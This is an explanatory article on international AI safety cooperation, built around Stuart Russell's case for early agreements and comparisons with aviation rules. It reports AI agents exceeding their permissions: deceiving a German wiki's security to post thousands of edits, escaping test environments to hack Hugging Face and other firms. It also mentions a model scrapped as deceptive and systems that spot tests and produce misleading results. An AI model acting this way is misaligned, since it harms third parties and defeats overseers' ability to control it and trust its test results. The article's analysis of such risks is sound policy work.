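# International cooperation on AI safety: Stuart Russell's case for starting early, the aviation and nuclear comparisons, and the obstacles

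## What is international cooperation on AI safety, and who is Stuart Russell?

International cooperation on AI safety is the work states do together to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It ranges from sharing accident reports to signing treaties that would limit what anyone may build. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of its best-known advocates. On 20 February 2026, he introduced a panel of ministers and officials in New Delhi. He divided the task into two challenges, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The technical challenge is to find out how to build AI systems that operate safely and ethically. The governance challenge is to ensure that "those are the systems and only those systems get built".

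A research group could solve the technical problem and publish its method, yet have no way to make a competitor use it if the competitor finds it too slow or too expensive. If the competitor works in another country, the group's own government can do little about it either. Russell said global coordination is needed because the harms cross borders, and he gave psychological damage to the next generation and the loss of human control altogether as examples. He said states must coordinate so that such harms "don't originate anywhere".

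Russell spoke for a couple of minutes and did not explain why harms that cross borders make global coordination essential. That step needs an argument, because online fraud also crosses borders, and states cope with it, imperfectly, through national laws and partial agreements. Russell's two examples also differ in how much a government can do alone. It can regulate the chatbots that companies offer to children on its territory, wherever the companies are based, but it can do little at home about a system that escapes human control abroad. The case for bringing in every state that could build such a system therefore rests mostly on harms that nobody can repair.

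Russell thinks his own field has worked from a flawed design. In what he calls the standard model, a person fixes an objective, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the machine computes actions that achieve it. That did little damage while machines were confined to laboratories, but a powerful system acting in the world may achieve exactly what its makers specified and ruin things they forgot to mention. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an interview he gave that autumn, reports that he considers it impossible to align machines perfectly with human wishes. He proposes instead that AI systems stay uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests above those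 of the individual user, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

That autumn interview took place because OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had just scrapped a model after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). But the choice was OpenAI's, and the governance problem begins there. Russell wants a rule that would take the choice away from the company. He had stated it three years earlier in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), saying that developers who cannot demonstrate that their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Under such a rule, usually called licensing, nobody may build or release a system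 until an authority has accepted evidence that it is safe.

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A system at the frontier in one year may be ordinary two years later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they distinguish two dangers that call for different remedies.

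Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Russell's recent warnings about misuse concern open-weight models, whose numerical parameters are published for anyone to download. In the interview that Daily Baltic summarises, he said that users could strip the safeguards from these models and use them to make biological weapons, and that the models might be capable enough to pose such a threat within a year. Nobody can recall a model after its release. He suggested manufacturing computer chips with a built-in security lock that users could not remove.

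Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a system able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the report judged that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, could not yet work alone for long enough to cause loss of control. Later systems have made that judgement partly out of date.

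A small incident from the same year shows how a harm that starts in one country can affect another. In May 2026, thousands of agents run by OpenAI accessed a wiki used by German programmers, which they had permission to read but not to write on. According to the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), they got round the restriction, deceived the site's security systems and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips about the program they were running under. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits and says they went undetected until late August.

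A spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said the affair was not the first time that "control over AI agents has been lost". It fell short of the stricter definition because, as far as anyone has shown, OpenAI could still shut the agents down. The Commission began to investigate. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by December it was also considering formal probes of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic over agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. The companies could be fined up to 3% of yearly sales. A large market can therefore punish a foreign developer without a treaty, but it does so after the event, which is adequate when the harm is as minor as a defaced wiki.

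### Five degrees of cooperation

Cooperation between states on AI safety can be divided into five levels, from the least demanding to the most.

Governments give up little by sharing information. Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, told the New Delhi panel that reporting was the most critical piece of safety infrastructure to build. Under the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code that began with the G7 countries, 25 organisations in nine countries had by then reported how they manage AI risks. Cormann wanted a common format for reporting failures and near misses. He said this might eventually grow into an international centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories, with no legal or commercial penalty for companies that report in good faith.

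In joint research and testing, scientists from different countries work on the same questions, and sometimes on the same systems. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, an example of joint research, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of its advisory panel. The printed list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to take part. Joint testing is more sensitive because the testers need access to models that companies guard closely. Several countries have set up government bodies called AI safety institutes to test advanced systems and study their risks (the British one now calls itself the AI Security Institute).

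States use common standards to agree on what counts as safe enough and how to measure it. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, explained the need for them with an example from her earlier work on the country's airport. An A380 leaves such a strong blast behind it that the next aircraft must keep a greater distance, and an airline would struggle if every country it flew to required a different distance. The OECD's 2019 AI principles, to which 50 countries now adhere, provide a shared vocabulary and a baseline, but they are much less specific than a required distance between aircraft. Teo's Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, added that standards are only "strong on paper" if no agency can enforce them.

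Agreed prohibitions go further, because a state that accepts one gives up an option for as long as the agreement lasts. These prohibitions are usually called red lines. They forbid a behaviour or use of AI outright, such as a system copying itself without permission. The broadest proposal would prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, pointed the New Delhi panel to a petition on the subject with 130,000 signatures. States can agree on a prohibition without arranging to check on one another. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors.

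Verified limits on development are the most demanding form of cooperation. States would cap what anyone may build and let others check that they are complying. The cap might apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Verification could bring foreign inspectors or their instruments into data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. Advocates look to disarmament for precedents. In July 2026 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) hosted the launch of a proposed global compact on extreme AI risks. In GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026), the organisers cite the landmine ban and arms control agreements as initiatives to learn from.

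The New Delhi panel disagreed on how far up this scale states need to go. Cormann put reporting first, though he accepted that developers should occasionally pause to test and audit. Tallinn saw the main danger in the race between the leading laboratories and called for a slowdown. They probably disagree because they have different kinds of failure in mind. Reporting helps people learn from accidents they survive. Someone who thinks the first serious accident could be unsurvivable will want limits before it happens, and will accept far more intrusion to get them.

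### Declarations and treaties

A political declaration is a public statement of what governments believe or intend. It creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it risks, at most, damage to its reputation. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first AI summit in 2023 and recognised particular safety risks at the frontier of AI. Governments can agree on a declaration quickly, and even those that could never get a treaty through their legislatures can sign one.

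A treaty creates duties under international law for the states that consent to it. Governments normally sign first and ratify later, which in the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. If a party then commits a serious breach, the others have legal grounds to demand a remedy or suspend their own obligations. Many treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice, and there is no world police force to enforce any treaty. A treaty can be legally binding even if it provides no way to verify that the parties are complying.

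National law offers a third route, and the wiki case shows that it can reach abroad. The EU's AI Act binds American companies that offer their models in Europe, and The Brussels Times notes that the Commission gained new powers over AI providers under it in August 2026. This route works for jurisdictions whose markets companies need, but it does not reach a laboratory that sells nothing there.

### Who builds frontier AI

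As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased systems. Progress is quick. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The best agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

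An agreement on frontier AI that left out either the United States or China would thus miss much of what it was meant to cover. Other countries are in the position Teo described for Singapore, whose people rely on technology that comes from elsewhere and whose government does not always get to set the rules. Some of these countries, known as middle powers, still have enough wealth, markets or expertise to influence AI rules. The panel's moderator, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe, urged them to pool their resources and the leverage of their markets.

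### Stuart Russell

Russell was born in Britain, studied physics at Oxford and took his doctorate at Stanford. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to the Bennett School's biography *Stuart Russell*. For the first half of his career he worked on making AI more capable. Will Henshall writes in a *TIME* profile that Russell then became preoccupied with what happens if the field succeeds. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, which aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". He published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, in 2019.

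Russell also works on AI policy through two other organisations. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who have issued joint proposals to governments. Russell convened the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. He also leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which he said in New Delhi had several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliated organisations.

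Russell is an advocate as well as a scientist. He has campaigned since 2013 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. His association pushes for enforceable rules that go beyond the industry's self-regulation, according to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. Part of its money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a grant of $1.95 million for general support. Russell's scientific authority is strongest on the technical problem. Historians and diplomats are at least as qualified as computer scientists to judge whether rival governments can reach an agreement and keep it, though Russell has some practical experience in this area because he developed a seismic monitoring system for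 the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

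## Why does Russell want states to start quickly?

Russell has argued for speed since 2023, in testimony, talks and interviews, usually a step or two at a time. Put in order, the steps run like this:

1. Nobody knows how to guarantee that people will keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. The harms such systems could do cross borders.
3. The expected profit makes stopping harder each year.
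4. The heads of the leading companies say they would stop only if all of them did.
5. So only governments acting together can stop the race, and they need to start now.

The arrangement is a reconstruction, but Russell has made each of the claims himself.

### Control without a guarantee

Russell's central question has hardly changed in three years. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he studies how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). A year later he asked the question again and answered "Obviously, we can't" in a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024).

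He then asked a more hopeful question, whether there is a mathematical problem such that people are sure to be happy with the result however well a machine solves it. His candidate is the assistance game, a mathematical version of his proposal that machines stay uncertain about their goals. Such a machine would accept being switched off, because it is meant to avoid doing whatever would make the person want to switch it off. Researchers had one working in the video game Minecraft, but Russell admitted that they were a long way from telling people to replace ChatGPT with an assistance-game solver.

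Russell was no more satisfied in 2026. In February he recalled that Alan Turing had said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control, and added that "we do not yet have an answer to his question", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In November he said that a universal off switch for AI agents would be necessary but difficult to build. According to Daily Baltic's summary, the switch would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or erase by copying itself.

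Many people outside Russell's circle accept this premise. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists, says that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is more hopeful about the companies' plans. He told podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that their combination of methods could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

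Russell cites the AI industry's own estimates as evidence that failure is likely enough to worry about, since a missing guarantee doesn't show that by itself. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, he said that AI companies put the chance of human extinction at 10, 20, 25 or in some cases 50%. He named Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, as the source of a range from 5 to 50%. There is no accident record from which to calculate such numbers, and a tenfold range from one person shows how imprecise they are. But they do show that some of the people closest to the technology don't regard the danger as negligible, which is enough to sustain Russell's argument because extinction would be irreversible.

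### Harms that cross borders

In New Delhi, Russell only named some harms that cross borders. By November 2026 he was more specific. In an interview that Daily Baltic summarises, he warned that agents might steal insider information, use it to trade, and so help to bring about a worldwide economic crash. Agents had so far been naive about hiding such thefts, but he thought they might get better at it.

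Yoshua Bengio told the Senate hearing in July 2023 that the United States would have to agree on safety measures with China because viruses, whether computer or biological, "don't see any border", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. That autumn, CHAI published a joint statement in which Chinese and Western scientists called AI safety a "global public good", economists' term for something that benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing towards it. States tend to spend too little on such goods because each can benefit from what the others spend, which is a reason to cooperate even for someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched.

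### The $15 quadrillion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches people in every dimension. In his July 2024 talk, Russell put its minimum cash value at around $15 quadrillion, or $15,000 trillion. He said this was easy to show but didn't explain how in the talk. Such figures are usually calculated by dividing a permanent yearly income by a discount rate. At a rate of 5%, $15 quadrillion corresponds to an extra $750 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world economy now produces.

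That would be the value to humanity as a whole. Competition would pass much of it on to customers, so no company can expect to keep it all as profit, but even a thousandth of it would be $15 trillion. To describe the incentive, Russell said that a trillion-dollar data centre is not a lot of money next to such a prize, and that "this magnetic force coming from the future is pulling us harder and harder".

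Spending so far fits Russell's description. Five large American technology companies spent roughly $150 billion on capital projects in 2023 and were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026, according to the United Nations panel. Over the same period, the leading AI companies' yearly revenue rose from about $2 billion to more than $70 billion. Russell warned senators in July 2023 that private money on this scale makes regulation harder, according to FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023).

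Russell's claim that companies get harder to restrain each year describes the past few years well, but his own forecast suggests it may not keep holding. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt that he saw only about a 25% chance that the breakthroughs needed for AGI would come in time. He gave a 75% chance that the investment bubble would burst first, because current systems could not earn enough to justify the spending. If it burst, the financial pull would weaken, and states that had waited might find the companies easier to restrain. The rapid growth in revenue and capabilities since then counts against that forecast, but investment could still fall, and Russell has noticed a growing backlash against AI among young people.

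### What the company heads say

In February 2026, Russell told the news agency AFP that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally" because investors would fire them, as reported in NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026). Some had said this publicly, he added, and others had told him privately. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* describes a podcast in which Russell named two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and said both would stop if everyone else agreed to. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stop.

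This is weak evidence of what executives want. An executive risks nothing by saying that he would stop if his rivals did, and it makes him look responsible. Amodei's written proposals are also milder than Russell's summary of his views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he asks for outside testing and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He opposes a general pause. Competition between the companies is better support for Russell's claim. A laboratory that stopped alone would lose customers, staff and funding to the others, whatever its head believed.

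### Why governments, and why together?

The case for an international agreement depends on more than competition between AI companies. The three companies with the strongest public models are all American, so if the race were only between them, Congress could end it with a statute, without a treaty.

Foreign competition makes the problem international. An American government that restrained its own companies would worry about handing the lead to Chinese developers. In the 2024 talk, Russell said he hears "over and over again" from industry that companies cannot make high-confidence statements about safety, so a rule requiring such statements would stop them, and then China would take over the world. He answered that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements, so the problem is theirs and not the human race's.

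That is a good answer to a company that wants an exemption, but it does little to reassure a minister who believes a rival state will carry on regardless. The minister would need a credible promise from the rival. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, gives some reason to hope that rivals might make one. He writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. But a government that thinks it could control the technology itself would accept Browne's principle and keep building.

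### From a pause to a burden of proof

The first edition of Russell's AI textbook, in the mid-1990s, already ended with a chapter on what would happen if the field succeeded. But at that time, he told Handelsblatt, he thought dangerous systems were very far off and researchers would find ways to prevent harm as the risks became visible. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, when he began to see how a route to AGI might take shape.

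The open letter Russell signed in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. He said on the World Economic Forum's podcast that year that technology was moving fast and governments slowly, so developers should hold back more powerful models until regulation could, "in a sense", catch up. By September he was criticising governments directly. At a London festival, he compared the response to AI to humanity sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had been emailing for a decade to announce their arrival. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*, quotes him as saying, "We can't afford to take 30 or 40 years, we can't afford mistakes." He wanted governments across the world to set red lines, remove any system that crossed them from the market, and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue.

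In October 2023, Russell was already asking for developers to bear the burden of proof. That requirement would last until they met it, whereas a pause ends on a set date even if nobody has solved the problem. Explaining his reasons in a 2024 talk, he said that people who speak of "making AI safe" assume that the systems simply arrive, like an alien spaceship, and that someone must then make the contents harmless. He wanted engineers to build systems that are safe by construction. Developers would have to prove in advance that a system will not cross the red lines, as the makers of medicines and nuclear power plants must prove their products safe.

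In 2026 Russell told Handelsblatt that a recent letter calling for a stop to AGI was not meant as a ban. He said AGI could come once it was clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinced scientists and that the public broadly accepted. The added condition of public acceptance would let the public hold back a system that experts had approved.

Russell's language about governments hardened too. In February he said that letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty". *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) contrasts his plea with the hands-off approach of the Indian and American governments. In June he called for licensing in an article for the Guardian and told reporters that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung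 der Menschheit* (2026). That month President Trump instead signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

### A disaster as the best case

The most quoted part of Russell's case in 2026 was a remark he attributed to the head of a leading AI company. He told NDTV in February that the executive had said to him in private that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. Russell repeated the story in the podcast that Gardels describes and gave the executive's reasoning that if governments still failed to step in, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe might follow later.

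This is hearsay, and because Russell does not name the executive, nobody can ask him whether he said it or how seriously he meant it. Russell's two tellings agree, but that shows only that he tells the story consistently. Running an AI company also doesn't especially qualify someone to predict what legislatures will do. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, has issued a warning in similar terms, but a shared comparison adds no evidence.

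In the words NDTV quotes, Russell attributes to the executive the view that only a disaster will jolt world leaders into action, though the article presents it as Russell's own. He went on to ask governments to recognise the risks early, and he would have little reason to tour summits if he were sure that only a catastrophe could work. Even if the executive is right about politicians, governments would benefit from starting early, because after an accident they could adopt a text their negotiators had already debated instead of drafting one in a panic.

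### Agents outside their test environments

Russell told NDTV in February that humanity seemed to be losing control, and he pointed to Moltbook, a website where AI agents talk to one another. He said the agents had invented a religion and were proposing to use a language that people could not understand. This was weak evidence, because programs trained on human writing readily produce talk of religion and conspiracy, and they can do so without being able to escape anyone's control.

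Much stronger evidence came later in the year, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got out of their test environments and carried out the hacks that drew the European Commission's attention. Gardels writes that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face "went rogue by its own reasoning". He links the break-in to a training method that rewards a model for verified success, so that it pursues an objective by whatever means will work. If that explanation is right, the break-in was a small instance of Russell's King Midas problem.

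The incidents are directly relevant to the premise about control. The companies meant to confine these agents and failed, even though the agents were well short of superintelligence. The companies found out what had happened and disclosed it, so the incidents, like the wiki affair, were not a loss of control in the full sense.

The failures so far have been visible and reparable, which gives some support to waiting and learning from accidents, but only if future failures are just as easy to see. The United Nations panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and at producing misleading results. Inspectors can therefore learn less from a clean test result than they used to. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, thinks governments have had enough warning and should not wait for another.

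### Five years of negotiation in doublings

Russell's clearest statement about timing is in the same podcast, where he distinguishes two thresholds. At the later one, which he calls the loss-of-control transition, AI systems are so capable that they achieve their objectives whether or not people agree with them. The earlier one is harder to notice and comes when researchers need longer to find a reliable method of control than the time left before loss of control. Russell said that most of the people he talks to think "we have already passed that point". Gardels writes as if Russell believes the loss-of-control threshold itself has been crossed, but the words Gardels quotes support this only for the earlier threshold.

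After the earlier threshold, research at its present pace will arrive too late, and safety depends on slowing development. An agreement between states could slow it if it took effect before the remaining time ran out. Each year that states wait to start uses up a year of that time, and nobody knows how much is left. Russell's evidence that the earlier threshold has passed is a poll of his acquaintances.

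The speed of progress is easier to measure. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The United Nations panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. If that pace continued, it would grow by a factor of roughly 11 to 64 during a two-year negotiation.

| Length of negotiation | Number of doublings | Growth in task length |
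|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 to 3 | 3 to 8 times |
| 2 years | 3.4 to 6 | 11 to 64 times |
| 5 years | 8.6 to 15 | 380 to 33,000 times |

Agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day. A task 380 times as long would take that person about a year and a half of working days, and one 33,000 times as long would take around 130 years. The range is wide because a modest difference in doubling time compounds over five years. The panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months for the longer trend and 4.6 months since October 2024, which would give factors of about 540 and 8,400.

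There are good reasons not to treat any of these as forecasts. The measure breaks down because nobody can time an expert on a 130-year task. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains that it also counts a task as within reach when agents succeed about half the time. An agent that fails that often still needs supervision. The measure also covers only certain kinds of software work.

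The inputs may also run short. GDN Online's summary of the panel's findings mentions shortages of energy and high-quality data. Money is another limit. Capital spending by the five big technology companies grew about fivefold between 2023 and 2026, and another fivefold rise by 2029 would take it to nearly $4 trillion a year.

But progress can also be faster than projected. The ITU's 2025 report projected that AI would handle four-hour tasks by 2027, and agents did so well before the end of 2026. The panel notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further.

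Task length also doesn't measure danger, because loss of control depends on a system's propensities and opportunities too, and these have no known doubling time. The table does show how quickly the subject of a negotiation would change. If talks took five years, the final text would cover systems that the diplomats' scientific advisers had never seen when the talks began. Both Russell and his opponents can use this fact to support their case.

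### The case for waiting

David van Weel, then a senior NATO official, said at the London festival where Russell spoke in 2023 that if governments regulated AI as it stood, "in two years’ time it will be obsolete and probably inhibit innovation". Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, thought that laws are often out of date by the time they pass, and that too many would leave Britain dependent on China. Taylor also reports that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the pause letter "foolish" and wanted development to go faster.

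Russell gave the critics an example by telling Handelsblatt that nobody had a clear sense of what effective regulation would look like when the EU wrote its AI Act. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU has since postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The EU could do that through its own legislative process, but correcting a treaty usually means persuading each party to accept the change, including any that has come to prefer the flawed terms.

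The evidence about which rules work is also incomplete. According to the United Nations panel, dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but their effectiveness is rarely measured. States that signed an agreement now would be choosing rules without knowing which ones reduce the danger.

Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a lower bar. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. If the slower forecasters are right, a strict agreement today could hold back useful technology for two decades before the danger it was meant to prevent arises.

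Acting early is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that a catastrophe comes before a later agreement could take effect, *q* is the chance that an early agreement would prevent it, *D* is the damage, and *C* is the total burden of acting early, including the harm done by bad rules. Russell's case relies on *D*, which for human extinction is as large as damage can be. But a huge *D* alone would justify spending any sum against any catastrophe that someone can imagine, so the argument also needs evidence that *p* reflects a real risk and some mechanism that would raise *q* above zero. Younger's objection is about *q*, because rules that bind the careful and leave a determined rival free would impose a large burden and prevent little.

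### What waiting would cost

Policymakers need evidence to decide well, the United Nations panel writes, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The panel calls this an evidence dilemma and considers it "serious but not insurmountable", because better testing, monitoring after release and incident reports can all shorten the wait for evidence. It did not conclude that states should sign an agreement. At the launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said "my message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That is a political judgement, though a reasonable one to draw from the panel's findings.

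Disagreement among forecasters is also a weaker reason to wait than it seems. Suppose the true date could be anywhere from two to 25 years away, and an agreement takes five years to negotiate. If the date is early, a government that waits for the experts to agree won't have an agreement in place, and it will find this out only when it is too late to negotiate one. The record also gives little reason to assume a late date. The panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

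The worry about fixing the wrong standards is the hardest to answer, and it is partly right. But states can begin to negotiate without writing this year's technology into a treaty. On *The Trajectory*, a podcast hosted by Daniel Faggella, Russell discussed how coordination might begin with principles everyone agrees on before turning to the difficult questions. A ban on systems that copy themselves without permission will also stay relevant longer than a threshold for training compute. Van Weel himself wanted governments to regulate quickly, but with rules that can change as the technology does.

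Russell also answers the objection that limiting AI would sacrifice its benefits. He told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits do not need AGI, citing the specialised protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. This answer works best against people who treat all AI as a single technology, and is weaker for research that now relies on the general-purpose models a limit would hold back.

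Russell's argument would be almost as strong without the $15 quadrillion figure or what executives have told him in private. It would fail if there were a proven method of controlling AI, because governments would then only need to require that method. It also wouldn't call for a treaty if only one country were developing frontier AI. Its weakest point is the assumption that rival governments can reach such an agreement and keep it, for which Russell's public remarks offer more hope than evidence. He does have precedents in mind, and said in 2024 that AI will have to become "much more like aviation, and nuclear power".

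## What does aviation show about shared safety rules?

Aviation is the more encouraging of Russell's two precedents. States that agree on little else accept one another's aircraft and pilots, and they do so without giving any international body the power to ground an aeroplane.

The first general agreement on aviation, signed in Paris in 1919, recognised each state's sovereignty over the air above its territory. Aircraft flying between member states had to carry a certificate of airworthiness, and a commission updated the technical rules. The United States signed the agreement but never ratified it, and a separate 1928 convention covered part of the Americas.

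The *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, signed on 7 December 1944, replaced both. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common standards for civil aviation and now has 193 members. The rest of the system can be enforced because, under Article 6, a scheduled international airline needs a country's permission to enter its airspace.

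### How the system works

ICAO's Council, a body of elected member states, adopts standards for matters such as airworthiness, crew licences and air traffic control. National authorities apply them to their own manufacturers and airlines, and ICAO does not certify aircraft itself. A state that departs from a standard must tell ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if the Council has just amended the standard, and ICAO then notifies every other member.

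In return, under Article 33, members recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules for issuing them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and it may fly abroad only with permission from each state it enters.

For half a century, states largely took one another's word that they were applying the rules, until ICAO made audits compulsory in 1999. Its auditors examine a government's oversight of aviation, not individual airlines, and ICAO publishes the results (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). ICAO can't punish a state that does badly, but other states can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator does not meet ICAO's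 standards. China and the European Union have related policies. A state with a weak regulator may also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

This design partly addresses the worry that an AI treaty would lock in outdated rules. ICAO's technical standards are in annexes, which the Council can amend without reopening the treaty. A government that dislikes a change can file a difference instead of blocking it for everyone.

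### The distance behind an A380

Josephine Teo's example of the A380's blast also shows how much work goes into a single standard. Singapore was expanding its airport but had few runways and little land for more, according to the transcript published by Digital Watch. The gap behind an A380 had to be long enough to protect the next aircraft without wasting runway time. She said finding the right distance took research, then tests and simulations, including checks of whether it was still safe in a tropical thunderstorm.

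In 2005 ICAO recommended that any aircraft approaching behind an A380 stay ten nautical miles back. By 2008, after flight tests, it had cut the distance to between six and eight miles for other types of aircraft, depending on their size. Regulators could relax the rule with confidence because instruments can measure the strength of a given aircraft's wake, which stays much the same from year to year. But a developer can change an AI model's behaviour with an update, and the old measurements may no longer apply.

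### Investigating accidents without blame

Under Article 26 of the convention, the state where a serious accident happens must hold an inquiry. It must let the state where the aircraft is registered send observers, and it must share the findings with that state. ICAO's annex on investigations limits their purpose to preventing further accidents. It excludes apportioning blame or liability because a mechanic who expects a candid answer to lead to prosecution has good reason to keep quiet. Courts can still decide blame and liability separately.

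An AI version of Article 26 would have required Germany to open an inquiry into the wiki incident. American officials could have observed the inquiry, and every laboratory could have learned how the agents got around the restriction.

Civil aviation also collects reports of less serious events, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites the EU's mandatory reporting of them as a model for AI. Cormann's proposal to collect reports of near misses follows the same approach. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, observes that aviation accepts some failures but invests heavily in learning from each one. It argues that AI governance could do the same but has not yet committed to doing so.

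### Proof before release, and the giant birds

Before any accident happens, an aircraft manufacturer must satisfy an authority that its aircraft is safe, and Russell wants the same for AI. In his 2024 talk, he explained that he asks for proof that AI systems won't cross red lines because "safe" is too vague a property to prove. As a backup, he suggested a violation detector that nobody can remove, and an off switch.

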